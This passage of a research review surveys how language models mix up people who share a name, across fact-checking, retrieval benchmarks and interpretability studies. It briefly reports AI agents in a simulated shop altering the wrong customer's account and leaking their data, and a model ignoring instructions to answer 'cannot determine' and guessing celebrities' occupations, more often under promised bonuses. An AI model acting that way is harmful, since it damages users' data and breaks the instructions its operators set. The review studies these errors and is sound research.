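Another weakness, which Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, is that the method forces the model to decide who is meant from memory instead of from the text. This is especially risky with merged biographies. If the model follows the text, it writes that Dick Hanley the swimmer died in 1970, and a careful checker rejects the claim. If it relies on memory, it may write that Dick Hanley the football coach died in 1970, which is true, so the checker accepts the claim and the biography's mistake is not counted.

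Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, is more cautious. It first removes opinions and other unverifiable material. Then it looks for words or grammar with more than one meaning and checks whether readers who saw the context would probably agree on one. If they wouldn't, Claimify drops the whole sentence. Otherwise it clarifies the sentence and splits it into claims, with brackets around anything inferred.

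They also describe a case in which a checker reaches the right verdict using evidence about the wrong person. A text calls Stephen Miller, Donald Trump's adviser, the architect of Trump's immigration policies. A method that shortens this carelessly produces the claim that Miller "has been described as an architect". A search finds a John Miller who designs buildings, and the checker marks the claim as supported. Because the original sentence is also true, the mistake doesn't change the score.

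Researchers ran four claim extraction methods on 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot to see how often evidence fits only the shortened claim. They compared each extracted claim with a version that included as much context as possible. For 7% to 10% of claims, depending on the method and the search engine, both versions had support, but the evidence for the short one didn't support the full one. Of the four methods, Claimify had the lowest rates. Not all of these cases involve people with the same name, so the figures don't measure how often mix-ups happen.

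Claimify drops sentences that readers would find unclear, but that probably wouldn't help with a merged biography. The Hemming text is clear, and readers would take "Hemming" to mean the man in the sentence before. Claimify would most likely keep the sentence, fill in the first name and produce the claim that John Hemming studied physics at Oxford, which is true of one John Hemming. Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify only on the Copilot answers, so this is a prediction. It matters for current work because *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) uses an adapted Claimify with GPT-5.1 to split biographies.

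True statements can also add up to a falsehood when no names are confused. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan had a model rearrange true statements from summaries of books and television episodes into misleading stories. Existing checkers, including those that work fact by fact, scored below 65% at telling these stories from honest summaries, where guessing would score 50%. Making each claim clearer can't fix this, because the error is in how the claims are combined.

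Another approach is to tell the checker who the person is. *PolitNuggets* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find facts about lesser-known politicians, gives its judge the politician's name and an official identifier along with each fact. The judge's evidence is a set of snippets from several web pages, so the identifier helps only if the snippets show which person they are about. *PolitNuggets* also instructs the judge to choose "likely true" when the evidence is thin or ambiguous, but ambiguous evidence should make the judge more suspicious when people share a name.

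D-FActScore avoids some of this by deciding once, for a whole group of facts, which person they should match. That is easy in Wikipedia, where each person has a separate page. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student who isn't in Wikipedia but whose name appears on a LinkedIn profile and several lists of publications. Before checking a biography of the student, a program would have to work out which of those pages belong to the same person, and it could mix up people who share a name, just like the model it is checking.

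## When a model works from search results, where does the mix-up enter?

A model that answers from search results also has trouble sorting pages by person. Either the retriever fetches only the wrong person's pages, or it fetches several people's pages and the model fails to keep them apart. A better search engine would fix the first error, but it could make the second more common by finding pages about more people with the same name.

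### Fetching the wrong Abe Lincoln

Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) use the question "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" as an example in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*. The question is about a musician who shares the president's name, and the answer is the trombone. BLINK, one of the search systems they tested, ranked the president's Wikipedia page first, that of his assassin, John Wilkes Booth, second, and the musician's sixth.

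Leszczynski, Fu and colleagues (2022) note in *TABi* that 93% of the mentions of George Washington in a sample of Wikipedia refer to the president. A retriever trained on such text can do very well by always returning the president's page and ignoring the rest of the question. Finding the right page for a famous person is therefore little evidence that a retriever can distinguish people who share a name.

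To get around this, Chen and colleagues built AmbER sets, short for Ambiguous Entity Retrieval. Each set is a group of questions that use the same name. Some are about the best-known bearer, or head entity, and others are about the less-known tail entities. Every question must contain enough information to identify its subject. The question about the instrument does, but "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" does not, because it fits every Abe Lincoln.

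A program generated the questions from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. It collected names that several entries share, kept the kinds of facts that only one of those entries has, such as an instrument or a sports team, and put the names into question templates. The head was the entity with the most Wikipedia page views in October 2019. This produced about 79,000 test items, in 2,093 sets about people and 5,237 sets about other things, such as Apple the company and Apple the band.

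Generating the questions automatically leaves some errors. In one of the paper's own examples, the question is which battle Abe Lincoln fought in, supposedly meaning the president, and the answer given is World War II. Such errors seem uncommon, though. Seven people tried about 120 of the questions, choosing among three pages each time. They picked the right page for every question about a person and for 97.9% of the others.

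Chen and colleagues tested four retrievers. TF-IDF matches words and gives rare ones more weight. DPR converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and looks for similar lists, a method called dense retrieval. BLINK and Bootleg are entity linkers, which match the name in a question to an entry in a database. The table shows their results, in percent, for questions about people.

| Retriever | Right page first, head | Right page first, tail | Namesake ranked above right page, head | Namesake ranked above right page, tail |
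|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2 | 7.3 | 27.9 | 76.1 |
| DPR | 19.6 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 27.0 |
| BLINK | 40.5 | 24.6 | 4.4 | 27.6 |
| Bootleg | 77.1 | 59.1 | 3.7 | 28.7 |

The last two columns show the share of questions for which the retriever ranks a namesake's page above the right one, which Chen and colleagues call entity confusion. Bootleg was the most accurate system, but it made this error nearly eight times as often for tail entities as for head entities.

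The right page can't be first when a namesake's page outranks it, so combining the two measures shows how many failures involved a namesake. Bootleg failed to put the right page first for 40.9% of the tail questions, and a namesake outranked that page in about seven in ten of those failures. For head questions, a namesake outranked the right page in about one in six failures. DPR failed to put the right page first for 92% of the tail questions, but a namesake outranked that page in only 27%, so its top result was usually neither the right page nor a namesake's.

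The accuracy gap between head and tail generally grew with the difference in fame. Even TF-IDF favoured famous people, although it doesn't learn about fame from training. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because famous people have longer Wikipedia pages, which give a word-matching system more text to match.

### Do newer search systems do better?

Those four systems are old now, and at least one later retriever, TABi, did much better on the same sets. Leszczynski and colleagues trained it to give similar representations to questions about the same type of thing, such as athletes. From questions about famous athletes, it can learn that "team" and "play" suggest an athlete, then apply this to questions about obscure ones. Its average accuracy on tail items was 34.9 points higher than existing retrievers trained only on text. Training on several kinds of task accounted for 29.1 points of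 that gain, and the information about types added nearly six.

Nobody seems to have published AmbER retrieval results for systems from 2025 or 2026, so evidence about current retrievers has to come from related tests. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) reuses the AmbER sets, including an example with a basketball player and a musician both named Billy Preston, but only to test whether a system can recognize that a question is ambiguous.

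*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) compares BLINK and other methods on the biomedical part of GLADIS, a benchmark of acronyms with several possible meanings. BLINK was right 14.3% of the time. LELA, a newer method that relies on a language model, reached 65.7% with a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. With the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, LELA reached only 10.7%, so the improvement seems to depend heavily on the language model.

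AI papers that share a name provide another test. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) reports 148 papers whose titles begin with "PRISM", on subjects from pathology to model safety. Of 144,523 papers whose titles begin with a short name, 28,152 shared that name with at least one other paper.

Researchers searched for 1,400 papers with shared names and 1,400 similar papers with unique names. Each query consisted of the name and three words from the paper's abstract. BM25, a standard keyword method, ranked the right paper first for 85.1% of the unique names but only 59.4% of the shared ones. With E5, a dense retriever that searched abstracts as well as titles, the difference shrank from 25.7 points to 6.9. That is a large improvement, but the E5 test was easier because the three words came from the abstracts it searched.

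Ning and colleagues also limited the search to papers with the same name. BM25 chose correctly 30.8% of the time from the name alone and 70.6% with the three extra words. A language model that ranked the candidates by their titles reached 89.2%. Extra words helped less when two papers with the same name covered the same topic. With only two candidates, BM25 chose correctly 80.9% of the time when their topics differed and 63.4% when they matched. The same presumably applies to people. Adding "senator" doesn't help to tell Felix Grundy from Joseph Grundy, because both were senators.

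These results suggest that newer systems make better use of context. Ning and colleagues didn't compare well-known papers with obscure ones, so the results don't show whether the systems still favour famous people. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that dense retrievers still have a systematic problem with rare entities, so adding search alone doesn't make up for a model's poor knowledge of them.

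According to *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), dense retrievers also score a document higher when it uses the same form of a name as the query, even if another form, such as "Gomes" for "Gomez", refers to the same person. This could make mix-ups worse when a user types a short name, because a namesake's page that uses exactly that name might outrank the right person's page, which uses a fuller one.

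Some systems have the model write a database query instead of comparing texts, and this can also fetch the wrong person. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) describes a test on American company filings in which three systems each made 60 attempts to answer questions. All six confident false answers came from the system whose model wrote queries in SQL, the standard database language. Each time, it had treated different people with the same surname as one person. The testers chose surnames that several filers shared, so six in 60 isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

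A model can't tell two people apart if the search hides one of them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports that when a lookup hid a second matching record, many AI agents changed the one they could see. In a simulated shop, agents changed the wrong customer's account and leaked that customer's data. Both errors were less frequent when the lookup showed every match.

### When the documents cover several namesakes

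Most systems pass the model several documents, so the right one is less likely to be missing. Bootleg's top 20 results included the right page for 95.6% of tail questions about people. But those results can also include pages about namesakes, and the model then has to tell them apart.

Work on this second stage grew out of research on ambiguous questions. AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset, sampled questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. About half had more than one correct answer, and the task was to rewrite each of these into versions with only one. ASQA, from 2022, required a longer answer covering the different possibilities. Neither dataset was designed to test whether a model can separate namesakes in a set of documents. Questions can be ambiguous for many reasons, and Lee and colleagues found only 111 ASQA examples that concerned namesakes and came with supporting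 documents.

Lee and colleagues built AmbigDocs to fill this gap. For each shared name, they took the articles listed on Wikipedia's disambiguation page and cut them into 100-word passages. They then looked for pairs of passages about different namesakes that shared a run of four to nine words, which suggests that the passages have a common topic but are not nearly identical. GPT-4 wrote a question that the two passages answered differently. After filtering, 983 of its first 1,500 questions remained, and the researchers used these to train Llama-2-13b to write the rest more cheaply. They also searched the other namesakes' passages for additional answers.

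The result was 36,098 questions, averaging 2.9 answers each and covering 102,624 entities. Many are about places, organizations or works. Lake Whitney is the name of both a water source in Connecticut and a flood-control reservoir in Texas. Young Conservatives is the name of party youth wings in the Czech Republic and Britain, which have different age limits. *Cherry Bomb* is the title of a record by the Korean group NCT 127 and another by the American rapper Tyler, the Creator. Lee and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found wrong answers in 4% and passages that discussed more than one namesake in 2%.

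The Judge Day example, with its five types of answer, comes from this dataset. A program assigns the types by checking whether a response contains each correct answer and the words that distinguish each namesake, such as "Charles Bernard". It counts any response that fits no other type as merged, including one that names one judge properly and then adds another state without a name. Some "merged" answers may therefore be careless rather than false. Still, on 500 responses the program agreed with a human almost as well as two humans agreed with each other.

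Lee and colleagues gave five models the right passages for up to five namesakes per question. The table's last column shows the share of merged answers after the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt, each with a complete answer that kept the namesakes apart. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | None | Merged | Merged, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
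| Llama-2-7b | 26.9 | 32.1 | 15.2 | 4.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Mistral-7b | 32.8 | 41.9 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Llama-2-13b | 12.9 | 33.7 | 22.7 | 7.7 | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0 | 47.4 | 18.9 | 6.5 | 20.2 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4 | 38.9 | 25.0 | 12.0 | 3.1 | 21.0 | 12.8 |

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave more than five times as many complete answers as GPT-3.5 but merged namesakes just as often. All five models merged them in roughly a fifth of their answers. Adding examples changed that share only for GPT-4, where it fell from 21.0% to 12.8% while complete answers rose to 58.6%. GPT-4 could evidently separate the namesakes in many of these cases but didn't until the prompt included examples of good answers.

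### The same passages, separately and together

A cleaner way to isolate reading errors is to give a model the same passages twice, first one at a time and then all together. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Who's Who* with WhoQA, a set of 5,152 questions about properties, such as occupation, that namesakes have in common. For a question about George Washington's occupation, the passages are about the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. Two annotators checked that the passages contained the answers.

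When the models saw one passage at a time, they answered 91.8% to 98.2% of the questions correctly. When they saw all the passages together, without being told that the passages were about different people, their scores fell to between 9.9% and 83.8%. Llama 3 70B had the highest score with the combined passages, at 83.8%, down from 97.8%. GPT-3.5 dropped from 97.9% to 36.0%, and Qwen1.5 72B from 95.9% to 28.2%.

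Part of the drop occurs because an answer about three people has to be right about all of them. If Llama 3 70B made independent errors at its single-passage rate, it would get about 94% of three-person questions fully right. That leaves about ten points of its drop unexplained, and far more for most of the other models.

However, these scores don't measure merging. An answer counts as correct if it contains every occupation, even if it assigns all of them to one George Washington. Some answers scored as failures are also sensible. For each model, Pham and colleagues reviewed up to 100 questions on which the model had given none of the right answers. GPT-3.5 had declined to answer 99% of the questions reviewed for it, often saying that several people had the name and asking which one the user meant. Qwen1.5 72B had declined only 8% and often answered for just one person without mentioning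 the others, which is more likely to mislead a reader.

A warning about the conflict, together with examples, raised Qwen1.5 72B's score to 66.8% and GPT-3.5's to 58.9%. The two Llama 3 models hardly changed, because they already tried to list every answer.

### More recent models

Models released in 2024 still had trouble with AmbigDocs. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on 1,000 AmbigDocs questions. A response passed only if it included all the right answers and no wrong ones. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B passed 54.2% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 51.5% and Qwen2.5 72B 41.2%. Without documents, none passed more than 4.3% of the time.

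The researchers' method, MADAM-RAG, has a separate copy of the model read each document and propose an answer. Another step combines the proposals, and the copies can revise their answers in up to three rounds. This raised Llama's score by 4 points and the other two models' scores by 11.5. The documents hadn't changed, so the models must have lost some of the answers when they read them all at once.

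Methods designed to resolve contradictions can make answers worse. Astute RAG sorts documents into groups that agree with one another and answers from the most reliable group. This is reasonable when the documents disagree about one person, but when they describe two people with the same name, both groups may be right, and choosing one discards a correct answer. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 51.5% to 15.0% with this method.

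Wang and colleagues also varied how many documents supported each answer. In 200 questions with two right answers, one answer had a single supporting document and the other had one to three. As the imbalance grew, Llama's score with a single prompt fell by up to 8%, apparently because the model more often left out the answer with less support. A famous person usually has more pages than an obscure namesake, so this effect could reinforce the retriever's bias toward the famous one.

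The order of the documents matters too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave seven models 1,000 AmbigDocs questions and estimated how much each document contributed to the answer by measuring how much more likely the answer became when that document was present. Each question had about three documents, and for Llama-3.1-8B the first accounted for 69% of the total. All seven models favoured the first document, and shuffling the documents didn't remove the preference.

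Newer and larger models used the documents more evenly. On a scale from 0 (equal use) to 100 (reliance on a single document), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20.5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 24.3 and GPT-5 26.1, compared with 41.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Search systems commonly list their best match first. If that page is about the famous namesake, a model's preference for documents listed early would give it a further advantage, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

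Their other measure is the share of an answer's claims that the documents support. GPT-5 scored 81.8% and Gemini 92.2%, but this measure, like FActScore, can't detect merging.

GPT-5 also left out many answers in *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a test of ambiguous questions that take several steps to answer. About nine in ten of the answers it gave were right, but it found only 71% of the expected answers in one group of questions and 48% in another. It produced exactly the right set of answers for 21% of the questions in the first group and 13% in the second. The multi-step reasoning probably explains part of these low scores, so they don't measure trouble with namesakes alone.

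In 2026, systems could still merge people who share a name. A case study in *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the question "In what city was Paul Walker born?", for which the search finds several men. One system gave both Balwyn and Colac, two places in Victoria, Australia, as Walker's birthplace. Another noticed that the documents might be about different people. Search agents, which look things up over many steps, also often miss such ambiguities, according to *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026).

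### Which stage is at fault?

Chen and colleagues concluded that the bias towards famous people came from the search. They gave a model the right page and had it fill in a missing fact, such as the instrument a person plays. It scored 85.0 out of 100 for famous people (head entities) and 83.5 for obscure ones (tail entities), so it could evidently read both kinds of page about equally well. When it worked from the top 20 results of the retriever BLINK instead, the scores were 38.2 and 32.6.

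Chiang and Lee's biographies support this view, since they showed little preference for the most famous namesake. But giving the model a single page about the right person shows only that it can read, because the page contains no namesake to confuse him with.

The published figures also suggest that much went wrong after the search. BLINK's 20 results included the right page for 73.3% of these items about people, and the model scored 83.9 overall when given only the right page. If it had used that page equally well among 20, it would have scored about 61, but it scored 34.4. Other irrelevant pages may have caused some of this loss, but often the right page was among the results and the model answered from a different one.

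Supplying the correct documents therefore separates the two stages only if those documents include the namesakes' pages. Lee and colleagues included them, so retrieval could not have caused the merged answers in their main test. They also ran the same questions with other sets of documents, which shows how much GPT-4's score fell at each step. The score is the share of the words in the correct answers that appeared in GPT-4's responses.

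| Documents given to GPT-4 | Share of correct answers recovered |
|---|---|
| One right passage at a time | 85.5% |
| The right passages for all the namesakes | 63.2% |
| Those passages, plus search results to make five | 50.9% |
| Five search results only | 41.0% |

Combining the namesakes' passages caused the largest loss, 22 points. Distracting search results lowered the score by another 12 points, and relying on the search alone lowered it by 10 more. In that last condition, the five results included only 1.2 of the right passages on average. Combining the namesakes' passages also caused the largest loss for the other four models. This measure counts missing answers, not merged ones. Lee and colleagues published the share of merged answers only for tests with the right passages alone, so we don't know whether more documents also lead to more merging.

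Searching and reading both cause mix-ups, but of different kinds. If the search returns only pages about a famous namesake, the model substitutes that person for the one the user meant. This is the main risk when someone asks about an obscure person who shares a famous name. Merging, in which the model combines facts about different people, happens while it reads the results and writes the answer, and even perfect search results don't prevent it. When a question leaves open who is meant, the reading stage seems to cause more of the errors.

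That last conclusion rests mostly on models from 2023 and 2024. Yang and colleagues gave the right documents to GPT-5 and other models of the time but didn't count merged answers, and nobody else seems to have published that count for a model released since. The test also requires control over what the model reads, so nobody outside Google can repeat the MacIsaac search with only the fiddler's pages and check whether the convictions disappear from the answer.

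## When a model answers from memory, how does a name lead to the wrong person?

To find out how a model answering from memory arrived at the wrong person, researchers have to examine the numbers it computes between reading the name and writing the answer, because there are no documents to remove or rearrange. They can explain fairly well how a model gets from a name to an answer when the name belongs to one person. But they have hardly studied shared names this way, so the explanation for namesakes is partly inference.

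### From a name to a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and then a feed-forward network works on each vector separately and adds information stored in its weights during training. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to predict the next token.

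*How do language models learn facts?* summarizes earlier research on how these parts work together. For a sentence that begins "Dick Hanley was born in", the steps would be:

1. In the earliest layers, attention gathers "Dick" and "Hanley" into one vector at the last token of the name.
2. The feed-forward networks treat that vector like a key in a database. They add the facts that training has tied to the name, such as a sport, a university or a date, whether or not the sentence calls for them.
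3. In later layers, attention at the end of the sentence uses "was born in" to select the matching fact and copies it to the last position, where it becomes the likeliest continuation.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar steps in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They ran the model on one song it had facts about and on another it didn't, then copied vectors from the first run into the second, one place at a time, and measured how much of the right answer each copy restored. The useful information was at the last token of the title in the earlier layers and at the end of the prompt in the later ones.

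Training experiments also suggest that the third step is separate from the stored facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, small models first learned general patterns, such as how common each university was, then made almost no progress for a while before they began to learn about individuals. The delay disappeared when the researchers supplied attention patterns from a model that had already passed this stage, so a model apparently has to learn where to direct its attention before it can store much about anyone.

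### Where two namesakes would collide

A shared name causes trouble in the second step. If the name works as a key, the swimmer and the coach share that key. The vector for "Dick Hanley" could then contain both birth years, 1936 and 1894, along with facts about swimming and football. The third step selects a kind of fact, but "was born in" doesn't indicate which man is meant. Both years fit, so the model writes whichever has the stronger signal.

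A biography repeats this competition for every fact. Suppose the swimmer's fact wins nine times out of ten, and each result is independent of the others. The chance that a biography with ten facts describes only the swimmer is then

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

so about two in three biographies would contain something from the coach's life. Real models should do better than this, because each sentence about swimming makes further facts about the swimmer more likely.

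Context can help to separate the two men, but only words before the name can change the name's vector, because attention in these models doesn't reach later words. In "the swimmer Dick Hanley", the word "swimmer" can change the vector at "Hanley". In "Dick Hanley, the swimmer", it comes after the name, so the vector at "Hanley" is exactly the same as in "Dick Hanley, the football coach". The later description can still influence the answer, but only through the vectors of the words that follow the name.

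There is some evidence that this second route works. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, to repeat a name from the prompt. When they blocked the surrounding words from using information from the name, the model often gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". With some prompts it frequently gave a wrong name or none. The surrounding words evidently affect what the model takes from a name, though repeating a name is much easier than choosing between two people who share one.

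In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) show this competition in an experiment. They further trained four small models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half had one biography each, and the other half had two that differed only in the person's university or employer. For comparison, they also trained a copy of each model without the contradictory biographies.

At each layer, they estimated what the model would answer if it stopped there. Both copies of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, became steadily more certain until about layer 40. The copy without contradictions then became almost completely certain, while the other became less certain as the competing answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern. For roughly half the people with two biographies, the models gave the answer from the second one.

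The researchers also made the models switch to the losing answer in 84% to 99% of cases by amplifying the attention components that most favoured it. For conflicting facts about real subjects, the figure was only 48% to 78%. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts, and that the answer depends on which circuit the prompt activates more strongly. If so, a word such as "swimmer" could separate the Hanleys by activating one circuit more strongly.

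However, these biographies describe one person with one contradictory fact, so no context could have shown which university was right. Namesakes differ in almost everything, which gives a model more clues for telling them apart but also more facts to mix up. The method is also less reliable in early layers, and the competition may start before the method can detect it.

Names that only partly match can interfere with each other. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes as names. Overlap between names was the main reason that learning the new facts disturbed older ones. It made little difference whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or codes. Identical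 names would probably interfere at least as much, but the experiment didn't include any.

### Do models separate namesakes internally?

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* measures how well context separates entities inside GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers ran the models on about 160,000 sentences, labeled to show which entity each name referred to. They took the vector at the last token of each name and reduced it to 20 numbers. If a model distinguishes the country of Georgia from the American state, the vectors for the country should lie close together and apart from those for the state.

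To measure this, they formed a cluster around the average of each entity's vectors. Purity is the share of the cluster that belongs to the entity. Inverse purity is the share of the entity's vectors that the cluster includes. Suppose ten sentences mention the country of Georgia, and its cluster contains nine of those mentions and three mentions of the state. Purity is then 9 out of 12, or 75%, and inverse purity is 9 out of 10, or 90%. The F1 score combines the two:

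$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.90}{0.75 + 0.90} \approx 0.82$$

Mixing namesakes together lowers purity, while splitting one entity into several lowers inverse purity.

The researchers calculated these scores for names with different degrees of ambiguity. A name is more ambiguous if its uses are split more evenly among several entities, as the uses of "Oxford" are between the city and the university. The five models scored about 0.8 to 0.9 at all degrees of ambiguity. On the opposite problem, in which one entity has several names, they scored 0.66 to 0.8. The two ranges can't be compared directly, because the researchers grouped the data by name for the first and by entity for the second. A score of 0.9 also doesn't mean that a model identifies the right entity nine times out of ten.

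The separation develops as the model processes the context. Llama-2 7B scored 0.38 before its first layer, where the two Georgias were mixed together, and 0.87 at layer 8, where they were clearly apart. That is early enough to be useful, since the competing answers in the experiment by Pham and colleagues diverged only near the end.

A model may contain this information without using it well. In another test, the researchers took a vector from a mention of a place such as San Diego and inserted it into a question asking which of two entities the mention referred to. Llama-2 13B answered correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was somewhat more accurate for entities with better-separated vectors, but the correlation was only 0.18.

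The study also tested the models under favourable conditions. The researchers entered each sentence twice and took the vector from the second copy. This got around the problem that attention can't look ahead, but a user normally writes a question only once. The researchers also left out entities with fewer than five mentions, which probably removed many of the obscure people whom models are most likely to confuse. Finally, they reduced each vector to 20 numbers with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find differences. The scores show that the differences exist, but the model has no labels to help it find them.

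A request for a biography of Dick Hanley gives much less context than these sentences do. If two users type the same request, one meaning the swimmer and the other the coach, the model computes the same vectors for both. It cannot distinguish the two men at that point because nothing in the text indicates which one is meant.

### How a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

A model often has few or no facts about the person in a question, and the best response is to say so. Initial training doesn't encourage this, because the model always has to predict another token. As soon as the small models in *How do language models learn facts?* learned facts about individuals, they also began to give overconfident answers about people they had never encountered. Developers therefore train chat models further to decline such questions.

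A model that declines to answer questions about unfamiliar names needs some way to distinguish them from names it has facts about. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in Gemma 2, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They examined the model's vectors with sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into a small number of active components, many with a recognizable meaning.

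Across all four entity types, some components were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the strongest known-entity component, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated its counterpart for unknown entities. The film title *12 Angry Men* and the invented title "20 Angry Men" showed the same contrast.

When the researchers increased the unknown-entity signal, the smallest Gemma 2 model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they increased the known-entity signal, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss.

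The signals also affected recall. Attention components that fetch facts focused more on the names of known entities, and increasing the unknown-entity signal reduced that focus even for a name the model had facts about. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. They also required strong interventions, so in normal use the signals may have less influence than they did in these experiments.

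Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit that leads the model to say "I don't know" is active for any question, but a signal for known entities can suppress it. Michael Jordan's name activates this signal, so the model answers that he plays basketball, but it declines to answer about Michael Batkin, whose name doesn't activate the signal. When the researchers activated the signal artificially, the model consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

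This mechanism can fail because the model may recognize a name without having the fact the user wants. Even if the model has little else about the person, the signal may still suppress "I don't know", and the model then gives a plausible answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. Some of the known-entity signals were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer.

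Karpathy works in the paper's field, so the wrong answer came from something the model had correctly learned about him. Such errors are hard to detect from the model's internal states. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that these states resemble those of correct recall when a wrong answer draws on real associations with the subject, but look different when the model knows nothing about the subject.

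*Contrastive Projection* (2026) shows how known and invented names differ in Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. At a late layer, Tesla's name brought up alternating current and Curie's brought up radioactivity, while invented names such as Halvard Kessler brought up only pieces of the name. If a model puts the year the coach Dick Hanley died in the biography of the swimmer Dick Hanley, the mistake would probably look like correct recall, because the model did learn that year together with that name.

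### Could a famous namesake make an obscure person seem familiar?

These findings suggest how a model might substitute a famous person for an obscure one. Suppose someone asks where Michael Jordan, the mycologist, was educated. If nothing before the name shows who is meant, the name's vector is the same as in a question about the basketball player, so the known-entity signal should be just as active. By the time the model reads "mycologist", the signal may already have suppressed "I don't know".

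Later layers might use the word "mycologist" to correct this. If they don't, the model could give the basketball player's university or make up one that would be plausible for a mycologist. This is an inference, because neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Anthropic describe a test with an obscure person who shares a famous person's name. ChatGPT's low FActScore for little-known people is consistent with this idea but can't confirm it.

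A more recent study, *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026), is the closest test of what models do. Wang and Song wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave those people the names of 995 celebrities. They then asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna to label each person's occupation, age group and country. They told the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and to choose "cannot determine" otherwise.

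When the text contradicted the celebrity's life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, all the models followed the text. The problem appeared when the text gave no relevant information. From a sentence about Sheryl Crow's long walks and vegetable garden, GPT-5.6 Luna concluded that she worked in entertainment. Across all such texts, it supplied the celebrity's occupation 17.0% of the time, the age group 14.9% of the time and the country 6.8% of the time. It never gave these answers when the same texts used invented names.

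The effect seems to depend on the model recognizing the full name. Sharing only a first name or a surname with a celebrity had no effect, and changing one letter of the full name reduced the rate to about 1%. GPT-5.6 Luna also supplied no remembered occupations for the 14 celebrities it hadn't recognized in a separate test, though 14 is a small sample. The effect was strongest for people who had received steady public attention, while total page views made no clear difference. Yangfan Hu and colleagues likewise found that fame alone didn't explain confusion between scientists.

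A model can recognize a celebrity's name without making this error. Claude recognized 93% of the celebrities and Gemini 99%, yet both chose "cannot determine" for occupation, age and country every time the text gave no information. The instructions also affected GPT-5.6 Luna, which supplied the celebrity's occupation in 17.0% of cases by default, 29.3% when Wang and Song promised a bonus for specific answers, and 25.7% when they warned that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project. A model under pressure to be accurate could reasonably guess that a person named Sheryl Crow is the singer.

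The main objection to treating these answers as mix-ups is that most sentences about someone called Sheryl Crow probably do concern the singer. The model broke its instructions, but 98.6% of the specific answers were true of the celebrity, and it didn't necessarily misjudge who was likely to be meant. For a more common name, the same behaviour would more often give an ordinary person a celebrity's job. The experiment measured only the answers, so it doesn't show whether a known-entity signal produced them.

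Still, a clear description kept a person from being mistaken for someone else, even a famous namesake. When a user says little about the person they mean, the model has no such description to prevent the mix-up.

Wang and Song also asked models whether each name belonged to a specific real person they recognized. Gemini answered yes for 19.9% of the invented names, GPT-5.6 Luna for 14.5% and Claude for 5.1%. Some of these names surely belong to real people, but Wang and Song had excluded names that matched anyone prominent. So a current model can report recognizing a name even when no famous person has it.

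### Why training experiments rarely include namesakes

Researchers could test much of this directly by training a model on invented people who share names, but they usually give each person a unique name. *How do language models learn facts?* does this, and so does *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), which distinguishes its 200,000 people by full name. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) uses 10,000 people and states that their names are unique "to ensure disambiguation".

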